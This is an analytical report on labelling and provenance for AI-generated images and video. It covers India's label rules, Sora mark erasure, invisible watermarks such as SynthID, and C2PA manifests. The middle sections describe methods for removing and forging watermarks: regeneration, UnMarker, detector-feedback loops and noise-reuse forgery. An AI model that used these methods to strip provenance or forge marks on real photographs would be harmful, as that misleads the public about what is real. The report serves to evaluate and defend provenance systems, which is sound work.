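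This time, most of the objections were about how the ministry was making rules. The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, complained that the ministry kept adding changes during the consultation, which made it hard for the public to give a considered response. It was more worried about a proposal in the same package to make intermediaries follow the ministry's advisories and guidelines, which it said would create a "sweeping power" to issue binding instruments without a basis in law.

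The continuous-display wording still appears to be a proposal. On 6 August 2026, a minister, Jitin Prasada, described the labelling duty to the lower house of parliament. According to IANS's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* (2026), intermediaries must ensure "clear labelling" and traceable metadata, which matches the February rules. On 22 August, Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026) reported that the ministry might notify the clause on advisories separately, so it had not yet adopted the whole package. Neither report mentions a decision on continuous labels, and the ministry could still adopt that wording separately.

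### What continuous display protects

Like Florida's disclaimer, a label that is always on screen survives trimming, and it appears in every still taken from the video. A two-second opening label would appear in about 3% of frames taken at random from a one-minute video.

A continuous label also helps when someone cuts a few seconds of AI footage into a longer video. The label appears during those seconds and disappears when the camera footage resumes, so viewers can see which part it refers to, which a label at the start of the finished video could not show them. The proposed text does not specify whether the duration of "the content" would then mean the length of the AI footage or of the whole video.

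Continuous labels have the same weakness against cropping as Florida's rule, because one crop removes a fixed label from every frame. The April text, unlike Florida's law, sets no minimum size. A line of text in the bottom corner, 3% of the frame's height, might count as "clearly visible" on a television, and an editor could remove it by cropping out 3% of the picture.

India's rule for large platforms concerns how they display synthetic content, so a platform might comply by adding a continuous overlay in its own player. Downloaded copies of the video would not include the overlay.

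The proposal also does not change the rules for audio, because it replaces a phrase about visual display. A cloned voice in an audio file would still need only a disclosure at the start.

### Erasing a label: the Sora mark

OpenAI had already tried a label that was harder to trim or crop out than any the Indian text would require. Videos from Sora, its video generator, carried a visible mark that moved around the frame. Clips cut from these videos kept the mark, and a single narrow crop could not remove it from every position.

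A moving mark forces an editor to crop more only if it moves to the right places. Suppose a mark the size of China's minimum label switches between two opposite corners. An editor has to cut a 5% strip from the top and another from the bottom, losing 10% of the picture. If the mark also passes through the centre, a fixed crop removes more than half the picture, and most people would rather find another way to remove the mark.

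Services that offered to remove the mark from Sora videos quickly appeared online in October 2025. They erased it with software that replaces the pixels under the label with a guess at what the scene looks like there. This preserves the full frame and length of the video, so the method works regardless of how much of the picture cropping would lose or whether the label is displayed throughout.

Erasing a visible label takes little effort, because the user can see where it is and check the result by watching the video. Removing an invisible watermark generally means weakening a signal that the attacker cannot see, and without access to a detector the attacker cannot be sure that it has gone. The existence of services that erase labels shows that there was demand and that removal was feasible for at least some videos, but not how often it succeeded or how often a careful viewer could spot the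 repair.

A moving mark covers each part of the scene for only some of the time, so other frames may show what belongs underneath it. Movement therefore makes a label harder to crop out but easier to erase. Whoever erases the label also does not have to restore the scene accurately. The original scene can contradict a painted-over part of a genuine photograph, but the flooded street in the generated video never existed, so a plausible patch of water is as good as the one the model first drew.

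A bigger label should be harder to erase, because the software has to invent more of the picture at once. In this respect, an opaque 10% box would have done better than a small logo. The repeated pattern did best against cropping but probably does worse against erasure, because the software can work from the intact picture close by on every side of each thin piece of lettering.

India's rules address removal by restricting services. According to SCC Online, platforms should not let users remove, edit or hide the metadata or tamper with the label. This stops an app from offering a button to switch the label off, but it has less effect on someone who downloads the video and removes the label on an unrelated website. That website arguably offers a tool for altering synthetic content, and if so, the rules would require it to label the video again after removing the label.

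When someone uploads the cleaned copy back to a large Indian platform, the platform has to ask whether it is synthetic and then check the answer. An uploader who has paid to have the label removed is unlikely to say yes, so the check depends on any metadata the erasure software kept and any signal that remains in the pixels.

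## Invisible watermarks under cropping, regeneration and forgery

Once software has erased a visible label and saved the result as a new file, an invisible watermark is the only deliberate mark that can remain in the picture. Whether a platform finds it depends on how the provider embedded it, how much of the picture is left and whether anyone has attacked it.

### Embedding after generation or during it

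Google's SynthID adds its watermark to a finished picture. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes two neural networks that Google trains together: an encoder that makes faint changes to the pixels and a decoder that detects them. During training, the encoder marks a picture, software alters the marked picture at random (by compressing or cropping it, for example), and the decoder has to distinguish the result from an unmarked picture altered in the same way. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the decoder's mistakes while keeping the marked picture visually close to the original.

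Google chose this design mainly because one detector can serve all its image models, including future ones. The drawback is that the encoder changes pixels the model has already finished. A mark that withstands more editing or carries a longer message is harder to keep invisible.

Other schemes add the watermark during generation. Most image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps until a picture appears. Tree-Ring, an academic scheme, puts a pattern into the starting noise, so the mark affects the picture's composition. To detect it, the provider runs the process backwards to estimate the starting noise and looks for the pattern there, which takes more computing than reading a mark directly from the pixels. Stable Signature retrains the last stage of the generator so that every picture it produces carries a fixed message.

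Researchers call a watermark "semantic" if it may change the structure or content of a picture, and "non-semantic" if the marked picture looks identical to the unmarked one. In *UnMarker*, Kassis and Hengartner count both Tree-Ring and StegaStamp as semantic. StegaStamp adds its mark to a finished picture, strongly enough to leave slight visible traces. They argue that semantic marks are mostly in gradual variations of brightness and colour, while non-semantic marks are in fine detail such as edges. Fine detail is easier to disturb without anyone noticing.

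### Detection as a test against chance

Many watermarks carry a message of fixed length, say 32 bits. The decoder extracts 32 bits from any picture, marked or not, and the detector counts how many match the provider's message. Nearly all of them match in a freshly marked picture, while about 16 match by chance in an unmarked one, though sometimes more do.

The provider therefore sets a threshold based on the false positive rate it can accept. *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) required 23 of 32 bits to match, which happens by chance in about 1% of unmarked pictures. At that rate, a platform that screened a million unmarked pictures would wrongly flag about 10,000. Requiring 25 matches lowers the rate to about 0.1%, and requiring 30 lowers it to about one in 8 million. But with a threshold of 30, a marked picture escapes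 detection once editing has corrupted three bits.

Gowal and colleagues point out that the bits from real decoders do not behave like fair coin flips, so a false positive rate calculated on that assumption can be wrong. They prefer to calibrate the detector on a large set of pictures known to be unmarked. If *m* of *n* calibration pictures score at least as high as the suspect picture, its p-value is (*m* + 1) / (*n* + 1). The smallest possible value is 1 / (*n* + 1), so a provider needs at least 999 calibration pictures to work at a 0.1% false positive rate. The provider can also compare the suspect picture with known marked pictures, and let the detector abstain when the two comparisons are inconclusive. The calibration set has to resemble what people upload, because a rate measured on holiday photographs may not hold for logos or pixel art.

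### What a crop does to the score

A simple model explains why cropping weakens a watermark even when the mark covers the whole picture. Suppose the detector collects a little evidence from each of *N* equal tiles. In an unmarked picture, each tile contributes random noise with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In a marked picture, the average is slightly higher, by an amount *μ*. Adding up the tiles multiplies the signal by *N*, but the noise partly cancels out and grows only by √*N*. The detector's score, the signal divided by the noise, is therefore:

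- score for the whole picture = *μ*√*N*
- score after keeping a share *a* of the picture = *μ*√(*aN*), or √*a* times the original score

Keeping a quarter of the picture halves the score, so the loss is gradual.

Cropping also shifts the pattern, so the detector has to find it again. It can try many alignments, but each one adds another chance of a false alarm. Keeping the overall false positive rate at 0.1% over 1,000 alignments requires a rate of about one in a million per alignment, which raises the detection threshold from a score of 3.1 to about 4.8.

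The table applies the model to a watermark that scores 6 in the complete picture of the flooded street, with an overall false positive rate of 0.1%.

| Part of the picture kept | Average score | Detected if the alignment is known | Detected after trying 1,000 alignments |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 6.0 | 99.8% | 89% |
| Central 80% of each side (64% of the area) | 4.8 | 96% | 52% |
| Vertical phone crop (32%) | 3.4 | 61% | 8% |
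| A quarter | 3.0 | 46% | 4% |
| A tenth | 1.9 | 12% | 0.2% |

A mark that initially scores 12 would score 6 after the picture is cropped to a quarter of its area, so its detection rates would then match those in the first row. Providers can make a mark more resistant to cropping by strengthening it, though this lowers picture quality somewhat. They can also avoid much of the search by training the decoder on cropped pictures until it tolerates the shift, as Google does.

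The same arithmetic applies to shortening a recording. A 15-second clip from a one-minute recording contains a quarter of an evenly spread audio watermark, so its score is half that of the full recording.

Real watermarks are spread unevenly across a picture. Smooth areas such as sky hide less signal than textured ones, so a crop that keeps only the sky should lose more of the watermark than the share of the picture it removes. Small pictures also have less room for a watermark near the centre. In the first version of the Waterloo paper *UnMarker* (2024), a mild crop defeated only one of seven academic watermarks, and that one relied on background pixels.

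### SynthID's published results

By October 2025 Google had marked more than ten billion images and video frames with SynthID. Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O, a variant that Google offers to partner companies. It stores 136 bits in a 512 by 512 pixel image. They marked 10,000 photographs, applied 30 kinds of everyday edits at random strengths, and set each detector to a 0.1% false positive rate averaged over the harshest versions of the edits. They ran the same test on seven rival models, and the table shows the main ones.

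| Watermark | Detected after all edits | Detected after edits that move or cut pixels | Detected after all edits at full strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-O (Google) | 99.98% | 99.98% | 99.7% |
| WAM (Meta) | 91% | 84% | 83% |
| VideoSeal 1.0 (Meta) | 89% | 68% | 77% |
| TrustMark (Adobe), better of two versions | 79% | 41% | 69% |
| StegaStamp (academic) | 72% | 25% | 67% |
| InvisMark (Microsoft) | 70% | 61% | 60% |

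SynthID-O was weakest against combinations of edits at full strength, but the detector still found 98% of the marks. Human raters looked for visible flaws in 1,000 AI-generated images with and without each watermark, and SynthID-O added the fewest.

These are Google's figures for its own product, and the tests covered ordinary editing rather than attacks. The column for edits that move or cut pixels averages several operations, including rotation, so it does not give the detection rate after a crop to a quarter. Even so, the gap between SynthID-O and the others is too large to come only from a favourable choice of edits. Most rivals did poorly in that column, which fits the alignment problem, since several of the same detectors found nearly every mark after changes in compression or added noise.

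The results also cover only pictures that Google decided to mark. Gowal and colleagues say a provider can leave difficult images unmarked, such as almost uniform ones, because a mark on them would be either visible or fragile.

### Which companies use which watermark

SynthID is now the main watermark at both Google and OpenAI. OpenAI adopted it for images on 19 May 2026 and for supported audio on 31 July, according to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). OpenAI had earlier used a separate audio watermark in Voice Engine, its voice-cloning model.

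Gowal and colleagues reported that, as of October 2025, Meta and Microsoft had released watermarking models for others to use, but Meta had no public service to check for its watermarks. Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, had popularised an older method that hides bits in an image's frequencies, but the method's use was difficult to track.

Two large providers that share a watermarking technology can also share improvements to it, but a removal method that works on one company's pictures is likely to work on the other's too, unless their versions differ in ways that affect the attack.

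### Removal attacks up to 2024

*DeMark* (2026) groups watermark removal attacks into distortion (blurring, compressing or adding noise), regeneration, and adversarial attacks, which search for small changes that make a detector fail. Distortion needs only ordinary software, but it spoils the picture before it removes a good watermark. Adversarial attacks can leave the picture nearly unchanged, but many require access to the detector or a similar model.

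Regeneration was the first serious threat that required neither knowledge of the watermark nor access to the detector. In 2023, Zhao and colleagues tested an attack that needs only the marked picture. It adds noise to destroy the mark, then has a generative model restore the picture. On 500 photographs and 500 AI-generated images, it removed more than 99% of the marks made by three of the four watermarking methods they tested. When it removed 98% of the marks made by one of these, RivaGAN, the pictures scored above 30 decibels on a standard measure of similarity to the original, compared with about 40 before the attack. StegaStamp's marks survived until they added so much noise that picture quality suffered.

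Zhao and colleagues also proved that regeneration can remove any watermark, present or future, that changes the pixels by no more than a fixed total amount. After enough added noise, telling a marked picture from an unmarked one is as hard as deciding which of two overlapping bell curves produced a single number. In one of their examples, the noise is 1.16 times as strong as the mark, so the peaks of the curves are 0.86 standard deviations apart. Their formula implies that no detector with a 1% false positive rate can then find more than about 7% of the marks. The proof does not cover semantic watermarks, which may change the picture by more than a small fixed amount, and they recommended these as a defence.

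Kassis and Hengartner designed UnMarker to defeat both kinds. They observe that a detector must look for its signal in the same place in every picture. Individual pixels are a poor place because their values depend on the content and a crop can remove them, so they conclude that a robust mark has to be in the overall strength of coarse and fine variation across the picture. UnMarker disturbs those strengths, using a mathematical model of human vision to limit the visible change. The attacker needs a powerful computer, but not access to the detector, knowledge of the scheme or a generative model. *DeMark* reports that the attack takes up to five minutes per image.

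The table compares UnMarker with regeneration on five of the seven schemes, with 100 images per scheme and a 10% crop in both attacks. The numbers in brackets measure visible change on a scale from 0 to 1, and *UnMarker* treats anything above 0.15 as noticeable.

| Watermark | Still detected after regeneration | Still detected after UnMarker |
|---|---|---|
| HiDDeN (non-semantic) | 0% (0.19) | 0% (0.08) |
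| PTW (non-semantic) | 16% (0.25) | 11% (0.14) |
| Stable Signature (non-semantic) | 0% (0.31) | 4% (0.05) |
| Tree-Ring (semantic) | 79% (0.31) | 40% (0.10) |
| StegaStamp (semantic) | 95% (0.33) | 43% (0.08) |

A detector that still finds 43% of attacked pictures would be worth running, although nobody could rely on it to clear a picture. Kassis and Hengartner call that detection rate useless because it is lower than a random guess, but the comparison is misleading. Random guessing would also flag half of the unmarked pictures, whereas this detector was set to flag about 1% or 2% of them.

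After UnMarker, 98% of the Tree-Ring marks remained detectable without the crop and 40% with it. The crop alone left the marks above the detection threshold, but with little margin for further damage. A test that applies one edit at a time would miss this combined effect.

UnMarker also worked on SynthID, at least the version available at the time. The United Nations University article *UnMarker* reports that the attack cut SynthID detection from 100% to about 21%. The University of Waterloo's *Watermarks offer no defense against deepfakes* reports more cautiously that the attack succeeded more than half the time on watermarks including SynthID. This is the most important public result against a deployed watermark, and Google's figures do not rebut it because they cover ordinary editing. Google can update the decoder without changing watermarks already in circulation, so today's detection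 rate could be different.

"Erasing the Invisible", a competition at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2024, had many teams attack the same watermarks. *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* (2025) describes two tracks of 300 marked images each. Teams in the "beige-box" track knew the watermarking algorithm but not its settings, and teams in the "black-box" track knew neither. Knowing the algorithm made a large difference. The organisers scored detection at a 0.1% false positive rate and also scored image quality. *Watermark Overwriting Attack on StegaStamp algorithm* (2025) reports that the team that came fifth of 65 removed StegaStamp, the watermark that had best resisted the 2023 attack, from all 150 of its test images, with a quality loss of 0.130 on the organisers' scale.

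### The attacks of 2026

In *MarkNull* (2026), basic regeneration, a simple attack, failed against two recent watermarks, VINE and SleeperMark. The paper's own attack, which does not depend on the model that generated the image, lowered detection more on average than earlier attacks across the schemes tested. Ordinary editing is even less of a threat to the strongest watermarks. In *Hide&Seek* (2026), detectors still found StegaStamp and Tree-Ring marks in every image after most ordinary edits.

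Attackers also need to know less about the watermark they are removing. *Disentangle and Drop* (2026) describes a single trained remover that works on seven families of watermark and needs only the marked picture as input. The removers in *Hide&Seek* need little computing power, which weakens the argument that removal is too compute-intensive to do at scale.

*Watermarks Attack Watermarks* (2026) reports that adding a second watermark suppressed the original in all eight schemes tested and degraded the picture less than regenerating it with a diffusion model. A small classifier could also identify the original scheme from the picture alone, so an attacker could choose the most damaging second mark. This contradicts the common claim that watermarks are undetectable without the key. The results also suggest that a mark could be lost by accident, if someone edits one provider's picture with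 another provider's tool and the new watermark weakens the old one. The second provider's checker would still find a watermark, but the first provider's might not.

Most of these experiments used academic watermarks with public code, so their success rates do not transfer directly to SynthID, whose encoder is secret. Some older success rates may also be too high. *LiBRA* (2026) points out that a removal attack can overshoot. Flipping every bit of a 32-bit message leaves zero matches, which is as unlikely by chance as 32 matches, so a provider that checks for both extremes still detects the mark. To avoid detection, the attack has to leave about half the bits matching.

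Defenders are responding by layering watermarks. *Sequential Semantic-Non-Semantic Watermarking* (2026) puts a semantic and a non-semantic watermark in the same image, because the UnMarker attack uses different changes against each kind and has to limit the total visible damage.

### The impossibility argument

In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) proved that a better watermark could not end these contests if two premises hold. Their proof concerns strong watermarks, which an attacker with limited computing power cannot remove without significantly damaging the quality of the content. A weak watermark only has to survive a specified list of changes.

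Zhang and colleagues' first premise is that an attacker who has the prompt can tell whether a candidate picture answers it at least as well as the watermarked one. They argue that checking a picture is no harder than making it, and that AI models can do the checking. For images, they used a model trained on human preferences.

The other premise is that the attacker can make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality, such as having an image model repaint one small patch. The attack can tolerate many failed changes, because the attacker discards any that make the picture worse. But successful changes must be able to lead, step by step, from any good response to any other, and after enough of them the result must no longer depend on the starting point.

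The proof then follows in three steps:

- The attacker starts with the marked picture, makes a change, keeps it if quality has not fallen, and repeats.
- After enough rounds, the result is close to a random draw from all the good responses to the prompt. It no longer depends on the original picture or on the provider's secret key.
- The detector can flag such a picture only as often as it flags any unmarked one, which is its false positive rate.

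A detector with a 0.1% false positive rate would therefore miss 99.9% of these pictures. Adjusting the threshold would not help the provider, because a detector that caught most of them would also flag most unmarked pictures. The simplest version of the theorem guarantees a success rate of only about 50%, because it assumes a good path only from pictures of at least median quality. With a stronger assumption about the paths, the success rate approaches 100% minus the false positive rate.

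Zhang and colleagues defend the second premise by observing that a watermark also needs many acceptable responses to a prompt, since the provider marks a picture by steering towards some of them. This shows that there must be many good pictures, but not that small changes can turn one into another or that few such changes would be enough.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on two image watermarks, with 100 accepted changes per picture. The average p-value rose from about 0.000006 to 0.059 for Stable Signature and from about 0.00002 to 0.21 for an older scheme, so on average neither was still detectable at a 5% false positive rate. GPT-4, as judge, only slightly preferred the originals over the altered pictures. Zhang and colleagues call the image results preliminary because the model that repainted the patches was not much weaker than the one that made the pictures.

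### Cost, content and ordinary users

The theorem shows only that the number of changes an attacker must try grows with the time the random process takes to become independent of its starting point, and it sets no upper limit on that number. If the process needs millions of steps for a large picture, removal is possible in principle but impractical. Gowal and colleagues rely on this difference between what is possible and what is practical. They accept that perfect security is impossible and aim to make attacks by people without access to Google's models impractical at scale.

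The process is also limited because it does not preserve the picture's content. That may not matter to someone spreading a false report of a flood, who can use any convincing flooded street, but someone faking a photograph of a particular politician in a particular room needs the face and the furniture to remain. The attacker can count those details as part of quality, though then fewer pictures are acceptable and the paths between them may be longer or may not exist. This limit applies more to the theorem than to practical attacks, since regeneration and UnMarker already keep the scene much as it was.

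Zhang and colleagues say weak watermarks can still help keep AI output out of training data, trace a particular picture, and make misinformation more expensive or inconvenient to produce. Most people who crop, compress and repost a picture are not trying to remove its watermark, so the relevant evidence for them is the editing test, in which SynthID-O did very well.

That reply is weak because casual editing tools now redraw pictures too. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) used two general image models, FLUX and GPT-4o, to clean up images with Tree-Ring marks. After GPT-4o, the detector found 56% of the marks. UnMarker with a 10% crop left only 18%, but it is a specialist tool, whereas an ordinary user of a general model could remove a mark without knowing it was there.

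Redrawing a picture with a commercial model may now replace one watermark with another, because OpenAI has added SynthID to its supported images since May 2026. Open models that people run on their own computers need not add a watermark. A determined attacker can also use them to make an unmarked picture from the start, which is easier than removing a watermark.

### Forging a mark on a real photograph

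The false positive rate does not include forgeries, because a detector that finds a copied mark on a genuine photograph is working correctly. Raising the detection threshold does not help much, because a well-copied mark scores as highly as the original.

One way to forge a watermark is to average many marked pictures to estimate the pattern they share. *Rethinking Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks in Black-Box Settings* (2026) calls this impractical because attackers seldom have many marked pictures, but a subscriber to a popular image service can generate as many as the subscription allows. A bigger obstacle is that many newer watermarks have no fixed pattern. *SemBind* (2026) finds averaging largely ineffective for this reason against watermarks in the starting noise.

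*Rethinking Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks in Black-Box Settings* also describes WMCopier, a method that transfers an invisible mark to arbitrary images, which would include real photographs. Its developers tested it mainly on marks that providers add after generation. SynthID is one of these marks, but that is not evidence that WMCopier works on it.

*Black-Box Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models* (2024) shows that an attacker with one marked picture and their own image model can forge or remove watermarks in the starting noise. The attack estimates the starting noise behind the picture and reuses it, so that new content carries the provider's mark. Forgery and removal both succeeded almost every time, even when the attacker used an old version of Stable Diffusion against FLUX.1, an independently trained model. Changing the detection threshold was not an effective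 defence.

One remedy for forgery is to tie the mark to the content. Google trains SynthID so that a mark taken from one picture is unlikely to work on another, and *SemBind* proposes a similar link for marks in the starting noise. A provider can also keep a fingerprint of everything it generates and accept a mark as genuine only if the picture matches a stored record. A forged mark on a real photograph would then be rejected because the photograph has no matching record. Gowal and colleagues note that storage is costly and that false matches increase as the database grows, so a provider would probably have to delete old records and could then no longer tell forged marks from real ones on old pictures.

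Protections against forged watermarks don't stop someone from putting a photograph through the provider's own editor. If a photographer asks an AI tool to brighten a real picture of a flood and the tool marks its output, the mark is genuine, but it doesn't mean that AI made the picture. Someone who wants to discredit the photograph can still encourage people to believe AI made it.

### Why a public detector helps attackers

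Kassis and Hengartner designed UnMarker on the assumption that attackers could not check whether a watermark was gone, because providers at the time let only employees and trusted partners use detectors. Google and OpenAI have since opened checkers to the public, and other companies' software has been able to use OpenAI's since July 2026.

Public access to a detector lets attackers check whether they have removed a watermark. Suppose an attack leaves 43% of watermarks detectable. Without a detector, an attacker who publishes one altered picture has a 43% chance of being caught. With a detector, the attacker can make five altered versions and publish one that passes. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all five are detected is 0.43⁵, or about 1.5%. In practice, a picture that is detected once is probably more likely to be detected again, so the real figure would be higher, but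 still well below 43%.

A detector that shows its score helps an attacker much more than one that answers only yes or no, because the attacker can see whether each small change lowers the score. With enough answers of either kind, an attacker can also train a substitute detector and study it without sending further queries. The same feedback helps with forgery, where the attacker tries to raise the score.

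Providers can limit the number of checks, hide the score and watch for long runs of similar pictures. OpenAI's checker draws no conclusion about a picture's origin when it finds no signal. This caution is sound for readers, but it doesn't hinder an attacker who only wants to remove the signal.

Publishing the detector goes further, since an attacker can then run it without limits and calculate which pixels to change. Gowal and colleagues consider removal particularly easy in that setting, so they would focus on preventing forgery, for instance with messages that depend on a private key. Restricting the detector to newsrooms and platforms gives attackers less information, but a reader who doubts the picture of the flooded street would have to wait for one of them to check it.

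## C2PA provenance metadata when files are edited, stripped or misused

Attackers can use a public watermark detector to test their attempts, but a public checker for C2PA manifests does not help them in the same way because checking a manifest does not involve the private key that signs it. However, ordinary handling can separate a manifest from its picture, because the manifest is stored alongside the image data rather than in it.

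### How software builds and checks a manifest

When an image model finishes a picture, the software first writes a set of assertions, or individual statements about the file. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non-Synthetic Content* (2026), a guide for developers, lists the minimum for a new AI image: a "created" action, the time, the name of the tool and a source type from the IPTC's list. The source type for a picture made entirely by a model is "trained algorithmic media". Other values cover photographs altered with AI and composites with at least one AI element.

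One assertion must be a hard binding, a cryptographic hash that ties the manifest to a specific file. The hash must exclude the bytes that hold the manifest.

The software then hashes each assertion, lists the hashes in a record called a claim, and signs the claim. One signature therefore protects every assertion and, through the hard binding, the picture. The signature comes with a certificate in which a certificate authority vouches that the public key belongs to the signer, much as it would for a secure website.

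Certificates expire, so the software can also request a signed timestamp from an independent authority to show when the signature existed. Someone who checks the picture years later can then confirm that the certificate was still valid when the picture was signed.

C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) distinguishes "valid" manifests from "trusted" ones. A manifest is "valid" if nobody has tampered with it or with the content. It is "trusted" if the signer's certificate also traces back to C2PA's trust list. Anyone can generate a key and a certificate, so "valid" alone does not establish that the certificate names the real signer.

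### The current version and the trust lists

As of July 2026, the current specification was version 2.4, which C2PA released in April. C2PA keeps one list of authorities that issue certificates to cameras and software, and another of time-stamping authorities. Companies get certificates from authorities on the first list by putting their products through a conformance programme, which opened in June 2025. By 14 May 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed, and more than 120 other companies had expressed interest.

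These lists replaced an interim list, which C2PA froze on 1 January 2026. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative, an Adobe-led group that publishes C2PA software, content signed while an interim certificate was current will always count as valid under the older rules. But C2PA does not require checkers to accept the interim list, so two checkers that both follow its rules can disagree about whether an older picture has a trusted signer.

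### One AI picture handled four ways

Suppose someone crops the picture of the flooded street into a vertical version for a phone, using software that supports C2PA. The program checks the existing manifest when it opens the picture. On export, it adds a second manifest that begins with an "opened" action and names the original as its parent ingredient. It then records the crop, hashes the cropped picture and signs the result.

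After a crop, the new file holds both the original's manifest and its own, but a checker can test only the newer one against the pixels because the full original is no longer there. C2PA therefore has the editing program check the original when opening it and record the result. Anyone who later reads the file depends on that program for the link between the crop and the original.

In C2PA's example of a person editing an AI-generated image, the new manifest gives the edit the source type "human edits", and the AI source type stays in the older manifest. A website that displayed only the newer manifest would show that a person edited the image but not that AI made it.

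If someone crops a picture in software that does not support C2PA, some programs drop the manifest, while others copy it unchanged, so its hash no longer matches the picture. The copied manifest still contains an intact, signed statement that AI made a picture, but a checker cannot establish that it was this picture. The mismatch looks the same whether someone cut off one row of pixels or moved the manifest to an unrelated photograph. A watermark score, by contrast, falls gradually as more of the picture is cropped.

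If someone later exports a cropped file from software that supports C2PA, the software signs a new manifest that matches the cropped pixels, which can mislead viewers. C2PA's view is that the new signer "implicitly attests" to the earlier crop, so people who trust the signer can still trust the file. But the software receives only the cropped file, so it cannot determine what was removed.

A screenshot is a new file with no manifest, so C2PA warns publishers to avoid screenshots and work from the exported original.

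The picture also loses its manifest when it is uploaded to a service that strips metadata. Keeping the metadata would not be enough, because services usually compress uploads too. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) notes that recompression invalidates the hash even when the picture looks the same. For its copies to pass a check, a service has to sign a new manifest that lists the upload as an ingredient, as the editing program did.

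### Why a missing manifest proves nothing

A file may lack a manifest because the camera or AI model that made it does not write one, or because the file later lost its manifest. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a manifest as evidence of provenance when present and "silent when absent".

A missing manifest is weak evidence of whether a picture is AI-made, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose 10% of the pictures in a feed are AI-made, and 80% of those and 90% of the others have no manifest. Out of 1,000 pictures, 80 AI-made pictures and 810 others would have none. A picture without a manifest would then have about a 9% chance of being AI-made, compared with 10% for a picture chosen at random.

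A missing manifest would be stronger evidence that a picture was AI-made if nearly all cameras signed their photographs and services kept the manifests. If only 5% of pictures not made by AI arrived without a manifest, a picture with none would have a 64% chance of being AI-made. People with older phones would then come under suspicion for genuine photographs, which matters most for a witness who has filmed an abuse and has no other proof.

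C2PA gives inconsistent advice about content with missing or invalid credentials. In its deployment guidance, it tells readers to treat such content "cautiously". In its explainer, it answers "Maybe" when asked whether people should distrust it, then says that nobody should assume anything about a file's trustworthiness purely from whether it has credentials. The explainer's advice fits present conditions better.

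### Recovering a lost manifest

C2PA's remedy for stripping is to keep a copy of the manifest elsewhere and give the picture a way back to it. C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the technical specification, calls this link a soft binding and allows two kinds:

- With a watermark, the hidden message is a short identifier, which the checker uses to look up the stored manifest.
- With a fingerprint, the checker searches the provider's stored fingerprints for a close match to the suspect copy and opens the manifest that goes with it.

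A manifest that someone can find this way is a "durable" Content Credential. Version 2.2 of the specification, published in May 2025, added a standard interface for the lookup and a field where software can record that it recovered an ingredient's manifest by soft binding.

Recovering the stored manifest makes a large difference for a screenshot of the flooded street, because the manifest can list the tool, the time and the earlier edits. If it also contains a thumbnail, a reader can compare the screenshot with the original and see what somebody cut off or painted in.

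When a checker relies on a watermark to find the manifest, removing the watermark breaks the link, and a forged watermark can connect a real photograph to the record of an AI image. The lookup also works only if the repository is online and open to whoever is checking.

Fingerprinting leaves the pixels unchanged, but two different pictures can have the same fingerprint, and an attacker can alter a picture until it matches someone else's and inherits that picture's provenance record. A fingerprint of the whole picture also stops matching when only part of the picture remains or when it becomes an inset in a larger one. A watermark is therefore the better link to the record after a heavy crop, as long as enough of its signal remains.

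Even a successful lookup retrieves a record of the original, not the copy. The screenshot's hash does not match the one in the stored manifest, so the checker can't tell whether the person who took the screenshot changed anything first.

### Which combinations Microsoft judged reliable

*Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) analyzes what a checker could conclude from a manifest, a watermark and a fingerprint together. The researchers work at Microsoft, which co-founded C2PA. They assume that a provider generates and signs its media online, uses all three methods and keeps databases that connect them.

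They listed 60 combinations of results that attacks and errors could produce. Only 20 gave high confidence that the file is exactly what the provider signed and that the record is unaltered. In 16 of these, the file has a manifest and the hash matches. In the other four, the manifest is missing or does not match, but the watermark leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches. They rated 28 of the remaining 40 low or lowest, and concluded that the checker could not assert anything in the other 12.

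All 20 reliable combinations depend on an exact hash match. A watermark can lead to the right record, but only the hash can confirm that the record describes the file being checked. If someone forges a watermark onto a photograph, it leads to a record whose hash does not match, and the result drops to low confidence.

The table applies this scheme to the flooded street, assuming that its provider used all three methods.

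| What happened to the picture | Manifest in the file | Hash in the stored record | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Matches | Matches | High |
| Someone removed the manifest and changed nothing else | None | Matches, once the watermark finds it | High |
| Crop in supporting software | New one, matches | Does not match | High, from the new manifest |
| Crop in other software | Fails or missing | Does not match | Low |
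| Screenshot, or upload that strips and compresses | None | Does not match | Low |
| Screenshot that also lost its watermark | None | Does not match, if a fingerprint finds it | Lowest |

The analysis covers 60 possible combinations without estimating how often each occurs, so it does not mean that a third of real files would get a reliable answer. Young and colleagues expect most files to end up with no provenance until C2PA is more common.

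No combination reached high confidence through a fingerprint. The paper recommends fingerprints only for manual investigation, because false matches occur and a person has to review the candidates. That is sensible for near matches. It is harder to see why the paper also gives the lowest rating when a fingerprint finds a stored record and the exact hash then matches, since a cryptographic match should identify the file regardless of how the checker found the record.

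Their list also omits a case from the third row of the table, in which the manifest in the file matches but the watermark leads to a different record. An ordinary crop in software that supports C2PA produces this result. So does a fraud in which someone removes an AI picture's manifest and signs a new one claiming that a camera took the picture. Only the manifest from the crop lists the AI original as an ingredient. A checker would detect the mismatch only if it also read the watermark, but in the scheme of Young and colleagues it stops once the manifest passes.

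They recommend showing the public only high-confidence results and keeping the rest for investigators, because weak signals can mislead. After a trivial AI edit to a genuine photograph, the watermark alone may suggest that AI made the photograph, while a full manifest could show the original and where it was edited. The drawback is that viewers would get no answer about most copies that have passed through a screenshot or a compressing service, even when the watermark is perfectly readable.

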